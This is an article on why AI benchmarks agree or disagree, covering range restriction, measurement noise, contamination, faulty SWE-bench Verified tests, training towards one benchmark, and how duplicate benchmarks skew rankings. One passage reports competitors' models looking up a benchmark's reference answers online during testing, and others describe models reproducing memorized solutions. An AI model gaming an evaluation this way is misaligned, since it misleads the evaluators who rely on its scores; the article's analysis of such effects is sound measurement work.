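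The formula works quite well on real exam results. The textbook chapter *Direct Selection* uses data on people who took both the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests. Their scores correlate at 0.66. Among people who scored above 1200 on the SAT, the spread of SAT scores is 51 percent of the full group's, and the correlation is only 0.43. The formula predicts 0.41. The chapter also shows that dropping the people in the middle and keeping both extremes increases the spread and raises the correlation. With $u = 1.26$, for example, a correlation of 0.73 becomes 0.80. A score matrix that contains a few very old models and many recent ones may have inflated correlations for the same reason.

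The formula assumes that the benchmarks are linearly related with the same scatter everywhere, and that the evaluator selected the models by their scores on $X$ alone. Neither assumption fits AI benchmarks well. Scores bunch up near a benchmark's ceiling, and people usually pick models to compare by release date or general reputation. If selection depends on both scores, the correlation can fall much further. Among people who scored above 1200 on the SAT and above 29 on the ACT, the correlation between the two tests was only 0.25.

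In *Implications of Direct and Indirect Range Restriction for Meta-Analysis Methods and Findings*, Hunter, Schmidt and Le (2006) studied selection on a third variable, which they consider the usual case. They found that researchers who had corrected for it with the formula for direct selection had underestimated the correlation between general mental ability and job performance by about 25 percent. The formula is therefore useful for judging how much range restriction can matter, but not for calculating a precise correlation for the newest models from a leaderboard's correlation.

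### A correlation that changes sign

Sha and Zhao report a larger change. Across the 4,576 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard v2, MATH (competition problems) and MuSR (reasoning problems told as stories) have a rho of about +0.5. In a curated subset of 188 models, rho is −0.64 (95 percent interval −0.71 to −0.54), so the negative correlation is very unlikely to be due to chance. The subset consists of the models with public scores for every subtask, and well-known models are over-represented in it.

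Sha and Zhao's figures show that model size explains only part of the positive correlation, although they attribute the reversal to size in their introduction. Larger models tend to do better on both benchmarks, and holding the number of parameters constant lowers the correlation in the full set to +0.32 (for the 3,502 models of known size). The same adjustment barely changes the correlation in the subset, from −0.635 to −0.625. Among the subset's 111 models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, the correlation is −0.68. On the full leaderboard, MATH and MuSR correlate positively in all seven subgroups that Sha and Zhao checked, some of which they defined by size. Something other than size must therefore distinguish the 188 models in the subset.

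Holding size constant has different effects on other pairs in the subset. It almost eliminates the correlation between BBH and MATH (rho goes from −0.21 to −0.02) but strengthens the negative correlation between IFEval and MuSR (from −0.31 to −0.61).

Ordinary range restriction can't explain the reversal either, since $r'$ always has the same sign as $r$. Selecting models by their combined score could explain it, because if two models have the same total on MATH and MuSR, the one ahead on MATH must be behind on MuSR. If the correlation in the full set were +0.5, it would fall to about −0.64 in a group whose totals vary 27 percent as much. However, selecting models with such similar overall scores should also clearly lower the correlation between BBH and MMLU-Pro, which is still 0.96 in the subset. Differences in training style, which Sha and Zhao also suggest, seem a more likely cause, though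 their data can't confirm this.

Sha and Zhao advise anyone choosing between open models of 14 to 35 billion parameters to expect that models scoring higher on MATH will tend to score lower on MuSR. That advice relies on the subset, and it is doubtful because the correlations in the larger groups are positive.

By contrast, the rho between BBH and MMLU-Pro stayed between 0.88 and 0.97 in all seven subgroups, which is strong evidence that their overlap doesn't depend on one family of models or one size. The formula gives 0.88 for a group with 55 percent of the full spread. But groups defined by family or size still contain both weak and strong models, since a family such as Qwen has models of many sizes and generations, so the correlation could be well below 0.88 among ten close competitors.

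### Weak, middling and strong models

To test whether benchmarks agree less about models of similar strength, Perlitz and colleagues compared random sets of models with sets of neighbours in the ranking, such as the third to the seventh. Benchmarks agreed less about the neighbours, and the difference was larger in smaller sets. When they divided the models into three tiers, the average Kendall's tau was just under 0.5 in the bottom tier, below 0.2 in the middle and about 0.3 at the top. A tau of 0.3 means that two benchmarks order 35 percent of pairs of models differently. Scores varied most in the bottom tier, so range restriction in the other two probably explains at least part of their lower agreement.

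Tests that use images also overlap more among weak models. In *Redundancy Principles for MLLMs Benchmarks*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ranked multimodal models, which take both images and text, by their performance on MMBench, a general test of image understanding. They then correlated its subtasks separately for the 50 best and the 50 worst models. For the worst 50, most pairs of subtasks correlated above 0.6. For the best 50, correlations were much lower, and recognising celebrities, which requires specific knowledge, was largely independent of the other subtasks. AI2D (science diagrams) and SEED-Bench (another general image test) showed the same difference between strong and weak models.

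Zhang and colleagues think that weak models get better at everything at once as their basic abilities improve, while strong models differ in what they do best. They recommend leaving uniformly poor models out of redundancy studies. This makes sense if an evaluator will compare only strong models, but one who needs to sort a mix of weak and strong models should keep the weak ones in, because the representative benchmark has to work on them too.

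Ranking strong models also takes more questions. Zhang and colleagues drew random samples of questions from 18 benchmarks and compared the rankings they produced with those from the full sets. Half of the questions were usually enough for a correlation of 0.95 with the full ranking, but the top 50 models required more than the bottom 50. On RealWorldQA, which asks about everyday photographs, the top 50 required nearly 80 percent of the questions. These figures somewhat understate how many questions are needed, because each sample is part of the full set it is compared with.

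Sha and Zhao sorted the 4,576 leaderboard models by overall score and computed effective dimensionality (ED), their estimate of how many independent directions the scores vary in, for 500 models at a time. ED was 2.65 among the weakest models, fell to 1.40 in the upper middle, and rose to 2.52 among the strongest. If scores on the six benchmarks were equally spread out, the typical correlation between benchmarks would be about 0.50, 0.81 and 0.53, respectively.

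Sha and Zhao conclude that scores become more positively correlated as models improve, until the very top. The low ED in the upper middle is poor evidence for this, because ED depends on squared correlations, which ignore sign. Models next to each other in a ranking by overall score have almost the same total, and six benchmarks with equal spread and a constant total have an average correlation of −0.2. The same arithmetic affected Krakauer's residuals. The upper-middle models may therefore differ mainly along one axis, on which some benchmark scores rise while others fall. This would also fit the low agreement Perlitz and colleagues found in their middle tier, although they used other benchmarks and older models.

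The result for the strongest models doesn't have this problem, because their ED of 2.52 means the correlations are weak, whether positive or negative. When Sha and Zhao repeatedly drew 300 models from each group, ED was 1.08 higher among the strongest models than in the upper middle group (95 percent interval 0.81 to 1.35). They suggest that developers of the strongest models follow different training philosophies, some emphasising reasoning and others knowledge or instruction following. Among the strongest models, one benchmark would explain about 28 percent of the variance in another, compared with about half in the full set. Someone who drops benchmarks because the whole leaderboard has an ED of 1.7 would therefore lose more information about the best models than they would expect from that number.

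These are the strongest models on a leaderboard of open models, so the exact figures may not apply to the leading commercial ones. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) compares 34 models from ten leading developers, released between June 2024 and March 2026. The Pearson correlation between SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in real software) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) was 0.72 across all the models, but above 0.87 within each developer that had at least four. A developer's releases usually improve on both tests over time, whereas different developers also emphasize different skills. A customer choosing between companies' current models needs the correlation across developers, because the higher figure would overstate how well one benchmark can substitute for the other.

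### Noise and ceilings

Benchmarks can also disagree because their scores are noisy. A benchmark's reliability is the share of the variance in its scores that reflects real differences between models. Charles Spearman's attenuation formula gives the effect on a correlation:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\text{rel}_X \times \text{rel}_Y}$$

Low reliability limits how strongly two measures can correlate. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), which compares AI judges with human workers, the average human ratings for different occupations had an estimated reliability of only 0.093. Even a perfect measure of the underlying quality would therefore correlate with those ratings at only about $\sqrt{0.093} = 0.30$.

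When each question is marked right or wrong, the standard error of a test score is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is the model's accuracy and $n$ is the number of questions. On a 30-question test such as AIME, the standard error is 9.1 points for a model that gets half the questions right and 7.3 points for one that gets 80 percent. These figures may be too low. In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek found that repeated evaluations often vary more than this formula predicts, and AIME 2025 was one of their two test cases.

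Even when two 30-question tests measure exactly the same ability, their correlation depends on how widely the models' true scores vary. For models that score around 50 percent, with a standard deviation of 15 points in their true scores, each test has a reliability of $225/(225+83) = 0.73$, and the two tests will correlate at 0.73. If the standard deviation is a quarter as large, or 3.75 points, both the reliability and the correlation fall to $14/(14+83) = 0.14$. An evaluator could easily conclude from this that the tests measure different abilities. In the narrower group, each test would need about 700 questions for the two to correlate at 0.8.

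Dividing an observed correlation by the square root in Spearman's formula should remove the effect of noise, but the result is only as accurate as the reliability estimates. If those estimates are too low, the corrected correlation can exceed 1. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) cuts such values off at 1.

One way to tell noise from real disagreement is to add models that clearly differ. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, using ten tests of gender bias about occupations. When they first ran the tests on ten leading models, eight tests clearly detected bias but ranked the models differently by how biased they were. Kendall's W, which measures agreement among rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, was only 0.07 for these eight, below the 0.12 that random rankings would average. Most of the tests were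 also unreliable, meaning that one half of a test's questions ranked the models very differently from the other half.

Guey and colleagues then added six weaker models. The reliability of Marked Personas, a test of how models describe invented people, rose from 0.39 to 0.71, but agreement between tests still didn't differ from chance. They conclude that the tests probably measure different things.

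Noise could still explain much of the disagreement, even with the weaker models included. With those models, BiasLab had a reliability of 0.22 and OpinionQA one of 0.13. By Spearman's formula, they would correlate at only $\sqrt{0.22 \times 0.13} = 0.17$ if both measured exactly the same bias. The two most reliable tests might have shown whether noise was the cause, but the researchers didn't run them on the weaker models.

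Scores near a test's maximum have a similar effect. In the same study, leading models nearly always gave a neutral answer on BBQ, a widely cited bias test, so only 0.5 percent of the variance in its scores came from differences between models. Adding the six weaker models raised this to 10.8 percent, so a test that can't rank the leading models can still help rank a wider group.

SWE-bench Verified may be approaching this point. In Amin's data, the five best models at coding scored within 1.3 points of each other on it, while their GPQA Diamond scores ranged over 9.1 points. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so a score of 80 percent has a standard error of about 1.8 points. The order of those five models on SWE-bench Verified is therefore mostly noise, and we shouldn't expect any other benchmark to reproduce it.

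Ceilings on individual tasks can also make it look as if the models have become more alike. Sha and Zhao found that the ED of SWE-bench Verified fell by 28 percent as the average success rate of submitted systems rose from 25 to 66 percent. Much of the decline probably came from tasks that nearly every new system solved, which no longer distinguished between them. ED showed no downward trend on the 70 tasks whose variance had stayed roughly constant.

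A benchmark may also disagree with others because it contains unrelated questions. Zhang and colleagues compared four visual mathematics benchmarks on 37 models, and MathVista correlated least with the others. Between 30 and 40 percent of its questions weren't traditional mathematics, and many asked about charts or ordinary images. When they removed general image questions, MathVista's correlations with the other three rose significantly. Its low correlation was therefore not good evidence that it tested a distinct mathematical ability.

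### Rules for agreement tests

Perlitz and colleagues analysed more than 40 benchmarks, with results up to January 2024, and found that arbitrary choices could change whether two benchmarks appeared to agree. Tau between MT-Bench and the LMSys Arena, two tests of chat quality, ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on how many models were compared. The choice of reference benchmark also mattered, as AlpacaEval, a third test of chat quality, had a tau of 0.82 with the Arena but only 0.57 with MT-Bench. There was no standard procedure for comparing benchmarks, so they proposed rules for doing it.

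They recommend four practices:

- Compare a new benchmark with an average of several suitable benchmarks instead of a single one.
- Use at least ten models, and preferably more, drawn at random from the whole range.
- Judge agreement against how well other benchmarks agree with the same reference, instead of using a fixed cut-off such as 0.8.
- Report agreement separately for small groups of neighbouring models and for larger groups.

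Applying the first three together reduced the standard deviation of the results from 0.31 to 0.10. Perlitz and colleagues published software for this, called BenchBench, and a leaderboard of benchmarks.

The rules make results more repeatable, but not necessarily more relevant. A random sample of models from the whole range gives a stable correlation, but usually a higher one than an evaluator would find among the best models, so the fourth rule is essential for anyone comparing leading models. The relative standard is also lenient. It counts a benchmark as agreeing with the reference unless its agreement falls more than one standard deviation below the average benchmark's. If results are normally distributed, about 84 percent of benchmarks would pass, however weak their agreement was.

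Ten models are also too few for a precise estimate. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports an average rho of 0.79 between benchmarks in a collection of 421 models. It includes only benchmarks that share more than 100 models with each of the others, which keeps the standard error of each correlation below about 0.1. With 100 models in common, a correlation of 0.73 has a 95 percent interval of about 0.62 to 0.81. With only five in common, the minimum that both Epoch AI and Perlitz and colleagues accept, the interval is −0.43 to 0.98.

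Small samples are a serious problem for comparisons at the frontier, where there may be only ten models of similar strength. If two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.65 across those ten, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.91, so one benchmark might be a good substitute for the other or almost no substitute. Adding a hundred weaker models would narrow the interval, but the correlation would then measure how well the benchmarks agree across a much more varied set of models.

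## What happens when developers train towards the chosen benchmark

The agreement between two benchmarks can also weaken because people rely on it. Suppose one coding benchmark ranked past models in much the same order as a dozen others, so evaluators began to run it instead of the others. Methods such as Smola's use correlations among past models to choose representative benchmarks like this. Developers now have a reason to raise that one score, so they use it to compare training data, settings and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), and release whichever version scores best. Some of the changes they keep make the model a better programmer, which also raises its scores on the other tests, but some raise only this score. An evaluator who applies the old correlation to the new model will then credit it with gains on tests where it made none. The economist Charles Goodhart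 described a similar problem with monetary targets in 1975, now known as Goodhart's law.

The effect on the correlation depends on whether developers gain equally. Take the earlier example of two benchmarks that both test legal reasoning and correlate at 0.81. Suppose each model's score on the first benchmark gets a boost that has nothing to do with its reasoning, and let $b$ be the standard deviation of these boosts divided by the standard deviation of the original scores. The correlation becomes

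$$r' = \frac{0.81}{\sqrt{1+b^2}}$$

If the original scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the correlation falls from 0.81 to 0.72 when the boosts have a standard deviation of 7.5 points, and to 0.57 when theirs is also 15 points. If every model gains the same 10 points, the correlation stays at 0.81 and the ranking is as good as before, but predictions for the second benchmark are about 8 points too high. Neither effect shows up in the old score matrix, because it contains only earlier models.

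### Three ways to gain points on one test

Contamination lets a model recall an answer that it should have worked out, and it helps only on the leaked questions. Similarly, a model with internet access can look up answers during the test. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI gave a score of zero to runs in which competitors' models had looked up a benchmark's reference answers online.

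Tuning to the format means training a model on the same kind of question and answer as the benchmark uses. This raises scores on every benchmark with that format, so two multiple-choice tests can keep giving similar results while both become worse at predicting how models answer open questions. Train-before-test evens out this advantage by giving every model the same training.

Selecting the best of many variants can raise a score without any extra training. If a developer tests 27 equally good variants on a 500-question test with a standard error of 1.8 points, and their errors are independent, the best score will be about 3.6 points above the true level on average. If the variants differ in ability, with a standard deviation of 1 point, the winner will lead the average variant by about 4.1 points, but only about 1 point of that lead will be real. Variants of one model tend to make the same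 mistakes, so luck usually adds less than this.

Fresh questions in the same format remove the advantage from contamination and lucky selection, but not from format tuning, which can only be detected with a test in a different format.

### Fresh copies of an old test

GSM8K, a popular benchmark of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems, has been public since 2021. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI, a data company, wrote about 1,200 new problems of matching difficulty, called GSM1k, and tested models on both sets. Several families of models did worse on the new problems at almost every size, by up to 8 points. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's text also tended to have larger drops in score, with a rho of about 0.6. However, the leading models lost little, and all the models could solve many of the new problems. Contamination had therefore inflated some GSM8K scores, but the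 benchmark could still separate weak models from strong ones.

Competitions with a public and a hidden test allow a newer comparison of this kind. In *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge*, Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026) studied a contest for AI agents that carry out industrial maintenance tasks. They found a Spearman correlation of −0.13 between public and hidden scores for executing tasks and concluded that public standing doesn't predict hidden robustness, but 13 teams are too few to support that conclusion. In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) give a 95 percent interval of roughly −0.64 to 0.45 for the same correlation and call it only suggestive. For planning tasks, the public ranking did predict the hidden one, though not precisely, with a correlation of 0.69 across 20 teams and an interval of roughly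 0.36 to 0.87.

Neither result shows that the teams had overfitted to the public test. Teams of similar strength would produce a low correlation even without overfitting, and many of the 20 planning teams were tied, with only eight different public scores among them. Their average score was 11.3 points lower on the hidden test, but the hidden scenarios may have been harder. The GSM1k researchers could largely rule out that explanation because they had matched the difficulty of their two test sets.

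Scores can also fall without much change in ranking. A 2019 study rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, with new images. Accuracy dropped by 11 to 14 points, but the models stayed in nearly the same order. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* nevertheless cites the study as evidence that rankings suffer when the test changes slightly. An evaluator could still have used the old test to choose the best model, but not to measure its accuracy.

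Rewording a benchmark's questions is an easier way to check for tuning than writing new ones. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* reports that the pass rate on a set of 99 maintenance scenarios fell from 80.6 to 48.6 percent when researchers phrased the requests as vaguely as a machine operator might. Vague requests may also contain less information, so tuning to the original wording may not explain the whole drop.

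### Choosing the best variant on a public leaderboard

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined Chatbot Arena, where users compare two anonymous replies and vote for the better one. It found that a few large companies could test many private variants and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. Smaller developers generally didn't have this opportunity, so the ranking partly reflected how many attempts each company made.

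The luck in a winning variant's score disappears if the leaderboard discards the early votes and scores the variant again on new ones. New votes don't remove the advantage of a variant that voters actually prefer, for example because it is friendlier or writes longer replies. Such a variant deserves its place in a ranking of what voters like, but it may be no better at mathematics or coding.

The researchers also trained a model on different amounts of data from the Arena. With the largest share, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, while its MMLU score didn't improve. This is the clearest experimental evidence for the mechanism described above, because changing only the training data raised one score but not the other.

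### How SWE-bench Verified lost its value

OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and it became a standard measure of coding ability. In February 2026 the company stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites faulty tests and contamination as the reasons.

Each of the benchmark's 500 tasks contains a problem report from one of 12 open-source Python projects and the project's code from before the fix. The model changes the code, and hidden tests determine whether the change passes. OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4 percent, although three experts had checked every task before the benchmark came out. In 35.5 percent of the audited tasks, the tests required details that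 the report didn't mention, such as a particular function name. In another 18.8 percent, they checked for features that weren't in the report.

About 82 of the 500 tasks have these faults, so a model that solved all the others would score about 84 percent, or less if some of the unaudited tasks are also faulty. The best published score was already 80.9 percent, up from 74.9 percent six months earlier.

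A model can pass some of the faulty tests if it has memorized the original solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which are worth 6.2 points on the benchmark. One of them, a task on the Django software, required a parameter called `edit_only` that wasn't in the description. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

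OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task, over 15 turns of conversation. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks, and in one case Gemini did so when given only the task's identification number. OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model had memorized. The audit therefore shows that all three had been trained on some of the material, but not how much this raised their scores or whether it raised one model's score more than another's.

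The two problems make each other worse. Once the best models solve most of the sound tasks, the faulty ones account for more of the differences between their scores, and memory helps most on those tasks. An advantage from memory won't carry over to other coding tests, which is another reason to distrust the order of the best coding models in Amin's data. Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, now labels it "Flawed".

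OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but later withdrew that advice too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that leading models' scores on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, and estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken. Some are too easy to pass because the tests check too little. Human reviewers found that roughly 25 percent of all tasks are broken in other ways, mostly because the tests require something that the description leaves out. A model that failed every task in this second group could score at most 75 percent, so a model that scored 80.3 percent must have passed at least a fifth of them. It may have inferred the missing requirements, guessed them or remembered them.

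### A deliberate cut to one skill

A developer can also weaken one skill on purpose, which other scores may or may not reveal. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and planned to let anyone download its weights. According to Maier, the company had noticed that the model's hacking ability grew during training, partly because of security material in the general data and partly because of security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed the security material and tasks for the release and kept the general coding tasks.

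Moonshot measured the effect on an internal test with recently disclosed vulnerabilities in software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and must find a way to run code of its own choice. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5 percent of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81.0 percent, so the share of unsolved tasks doubled. The released version still did far better than its predecessor, Kimi K3, which scored 33 percent, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

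A general index would almost certainly have missed the change. *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, lists the ten benchmarks that make up the firm's Intelligence Index. They cover areas such as office work, coding, physics and long documents, but none tests hacking. Even if one did, and all ten had equal weight, a 9.5-point drop on it would lower the index by less than 1 point. The removal could also have lowered the coding scores slightly, but checking that would require running the index's benchmarks on the unfiltered version.

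Comparing the new model with the old one doesn't help either. The table shows Artificial Analysis results from *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026).

| Test | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 44 | 55 | +11 |
| Cyber Index | 41 | 64 | +23 |
| CyberGym-E2E-AA (software security) | 58% | 95% | +37 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding at a command line) | 13% | 67% | +54 |
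| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 47% | 52% | +5 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 59% | 61% | +2 |

The security scores rose much more than the general index because the rest of the new training outweighed the filtering. Someone with only these numbers would conclude that Moonshot had done nothing to limit hacking. Only the comparison with the unfiltered version isolates the effect of the filtering, and nobody outside the company can repeat that comparison without the unfiltered version.

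The general index had already hidden a much larger gap in hacking ability in July. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Kimi K3 an index of 57, three points behind the leader, Claude Fable 5. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2 percent on ExploitBench the same month, while the top US models averaged 76.2 percent. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a known vulnerability into a working attack (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). An evaluator who estimated hacking ability from the general index would have put K3 close to the top US models.

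### A second benchmark as a check

If developers train towards one benchmark in a cluster, a second one becomes useful even though it was redundant before. If a new model scores much lower on the second benchmark than its score on the first predicts, it may have gained points on the first that don't reflect the ability both benchmarks measure.

The check works better when the second benchmark is more redundant. BBH and MMLU-Pro correlate at 0.96, and with the 15-point spread used earlier, the typical prediction error is 4.2 points. If a developer raises a model's MMLU-Pro score by 10 points without improving anything else, the prediction for BBH will be 9.6 points too high. That is 2.3 times the typical error, which is large enough to notice. For a pair that correlates at 0.73, the prediction would be 7.3 points too high, but the typical error is 10.2 points, so the gap would not stand out.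 Sha and Zhao's rule for dropping near-duplicates would therefore remove the most sensitive checks.

A random sample of 300 questions from the second benchmark is enough for the gap in the first example to still be almost twice the typical error. The two benchmarks shouldn't share questions, as MMLU and MMLU-Pro do, because a leak could then raise both scores. The second benchmark also shouldn't be one that developers are training towards, and publishing the check on every leaderboard would give them a reason to train towards it.

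A shortfall shows that the old relation between the benchmarks doesn't hold for this model, but it doesn't show why. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* gives K3.1 Pro a score of 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, almost level with Claude Opus 5.5 (66.4) and ahead of GPT-6 Astra (58.2). On Terminal-Bench Science 0.1, which tests scientific work at a command line, Franzen reports 38.1 percent for K3.1 Pro, 63.3 for Opus and 68.1 for Astra. Moonshot may have trained more heavily on tasks like those in the first test, or K3.1 Pro may just be worse at science. Either way, the first score alone would have misled someone choosing a model for scientific computing.

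### Rotation, private questions and full runs

Evaluators can also replace a benchmark before developers have had long to train towards it. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose by 57 points in eight months, so they may have to do this often. Each replacement makes old and new results harder to compare. Artificial Analysis gave Kimi K3 an index of 57 in July, but Franzen's October comparison lists it at 44, presumably because the firm had changed the tests in between. Before evaluators can use a new benchmark to represent its cluster, they also have to run it on a few dozen existing models to measure how well it correlates with the other benchmarks, and developers may already have withdrawn some of those models.

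Private questions are the most direct protection against contamination. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) describes one such benchmark, AA-Briefcase, in which models produce spreadsheets, presentations and other office documents from thousands of input files. These tests are expensive because experts have to write the questions and, for open-ended work, someone must also grade the results. Outsiders also can't inspect them for faults. SWE-bench Verified had faulty tests even after three experts had reviewed each task, and similar errors could go unnoticed for longer in a private set. Developers can still submit many variants and publish the best result, so a private test also needs a limit on submissions.

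The third option is to rerun every benchmark in the cluster from time to time and estimate the correlations again. This is often affordable. *Gemini Takes the Lead* puts the cost of running the Intelligence Index's ten benchmarks at $547 for GLM-5, an open-weight model, and $2,486 for Claude Opus 4.6. The number of new models is a bigger constraint than cost. If the correlation between two benchmarks had fallen from 0.81 to 0.57, an evaluator with results for 20 new models would have only about a 50 percent chance of detecting the drop at the usual 95 percent level. Those 20 runs would cost between $11,000 and $50,000 at the prices above. Running each new model on a closely related benchmark can reveal a large gain by a single model much sooner, while the full runs show whether the problem has spread to the whole cluster.

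## How duplicate benchmarks distort averages and rankings

A near-duplicate benchmark does no harm if an evaluator keeps it as a check and leaves it out of the average. If the average includes both the original and the near-duplicate, the ability they share counts twice. The table shows two models' scores on two near-identical mathematics tests and a writing test.

| Model | Maths test 1 | Maths test 2 | Writing | Average of three | Average with maths merged |
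|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80 | 80 | 60 | 73.3 | 70 |
| Y | 70 | 70 | 78 | 72.7 | 74 |

X is 10 points better at maths and Y is 18 points better at writing, so X leads overall only if maths has more than 1.8 times the weight of writing. Counting all three tests equally gives maths twice the weight, which puts X ahead, but Y leads if the two maths tests count as one. Someone who needs a model mainly for calculations might want maths to count for more, but here its weight depends only on how many maths tests happen to be in the suite.

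Country rankings have the same problem, which the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) calls double counting. If two indicators with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ measure the same thing, that thing has a weight of $w_1+w_2$ in the total. Equal weighting is therefore still a choice of weights, and it gives the most weight to the subject with the most indicators.

*Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) measured how much exact copies of a benchmark change a ranking. The study ranked 354 model configurations by their average standardised score, using 5,371 scores that developers had published on 148 benchmarks. It then added four copies of one benchmark and ranked the models again, repeating this for eight benchmarks in turn. Models moved by 5.9 places on average, although the copies contained no new information. A model in this collection has about 15 scores, so four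 copies raise the copied benchmark's share of its average from about 7 percent to 26 percent.

Duplicate benchmarks can also distort more elaborate indexes. Epoch AI's capability index uses a statistical model that estimates AI models' capability levels and benchmarks' difficulties together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which describes the method, notes that splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty would in effect double its weight.

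In practice, duplicate benchmarks usually share only some of their questions. The OpenVLM Leaderboard, which ranks models that take images as well as text, averages eight benchmarks by default, including MathVista and MMStar. Lin and Lin note that 345 of MMStar's 1,500 questions came from MathVista. They found that one question about a timetable, with the same four answer options, counts towards both scores.

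### Merging two pairs in the physical-AI suite

*A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* shows how much double counting can matter in a suite of separately designed benchmarks. It narrowed a list of 51 benchmarks and 152 models to 12 benchmarks and 51 models. The 12 benchmarks cover different tasks and are often used in recent model reports. Each model has scores on at least eight of them, counting the audit's own runs. Of the 564 scores, 405 came from published sources and 159 from those runs. About 8 percent of the model-benchmark pairs have no score.

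Two pairs of benchmarks had rank correlations above 0.8: the pointing benchmarks, Where2Place and RefSpatial-Bench, and EmbSpatial and CV-Bench, which both ask about things like position and depth in a single picture. The audit ranked the models by their average over all 12 benchmarks, replaced each pair with the mean of its two columns, and ranked the models again on the remaining ten columns. Of the 51 models, 22 moved by three or more places. These are the largest moves it names:

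| Model | Change in rank after merging |
|---|---|
| MiMo-Embodied-7B (Xiaomi) | down 9 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 (Google) | down 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | up 8 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | up 9 |

The two models that fell are specialised for robotics, and the two that rose are general-purpose models that are relatively weak at pointing. Merging lowers the weight of pointing from two twelfths to one tenth, but its influence probably fell by more than that, because scores on the two pointing benchmarks have standard deviations of 18 and 20 points, compared with 6 to 13 for the other ten. If the audit averaged raw percentages, as it appears to have done, then for a model one standard deviation above the mean on every benchmark, 28 percent of its lead would come from pointing before the merger and 18 percent after it. Merging EmbSpatial and CV-Bench probably mattered much less, because their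 spreads are small. Some of the movement could also come from missing scores, since merging columns affects models with gaps differently from those with a full set.

The new ranking depends on a choice about which benchmarks to merge, so the audit doesn't present it as the correct one. A cut-off of 0.75 instead of 0.8 would also have merged ERQA with RealWorldQA, which correlate at 0.76. A high correlation is also not enough to decide whether two benchmarks should count as one. The OECD handbook describes two indicators of how ready businesses are for the internet, the share of firms that use it and the share that have a website. They correlated at 0.88, the same as EmbSpatial and CV-Bench, but someone could reasonably want to count both in full because they describe different steps in adopting a technology. The handbook advises considering what the indicators measure as well as their correlation.

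In the audit, the pointing benchmarks are the strongest candidates for merging because they still agree closely after adjusting for general ability. But a company building robot arms might want pointing to have two twelfths of the weight or more.

### Removing and reweighting benchmarks on a large leaderboard

Sha and Zhao ran similar tests on the Open LLM Leaderboard v2, where BBH and MMLU-Pro correlate at 0.96 and together make up a third of the average. They removed one or more of the six benchmarks and compared the new ranking of the 4,576 models with the original.

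| Benchmarks kept | Kendall's tau with the full ranking | Original top ten still in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| All except MMLU-Pro | 0.946 | 9 |
| IFEval, MATH and MuSR | 0.837 | 5 |

Removing MMLU-Pro hardly changed the overall order, but 1,477 models moved by more than 100 places. The leader fell to fourth, and a version of Qwen2.5-72B took first. By comparison, removing IFEval, the benchmark least like the others, lowered tau to 0.83.

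Sha and Zhao also tried every set of four benchmarks. IFEval, BBH, MATH and MMLU-Pro best reproduced the full ranking, with a tau of 0.943. This set includes both near-duplicates, BBH and MMLU-Pro. The full ranking counts the ability behind them twice, so a smaller suite can match it well by also giving that ability a large weight. Agreement with the full average is therefore a poor test of a smaller suite if the full average has the wrong weights.

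Another test kept all six benchmarks and used 10,000 sets of random weights. When every possible set of weights was equally likely, the leader changed in 38 percent of the draws, and 23 different models came first at least once. Weights drawn this way are often very unequal, with the largest of the six averaging 41 percent and the smallest 3 percent. When the weights were closer to equal, mostly between 12 and 21 percent, the leader changed in 12 percent of the draws. With more extreme weights, it changed in 63 percent.

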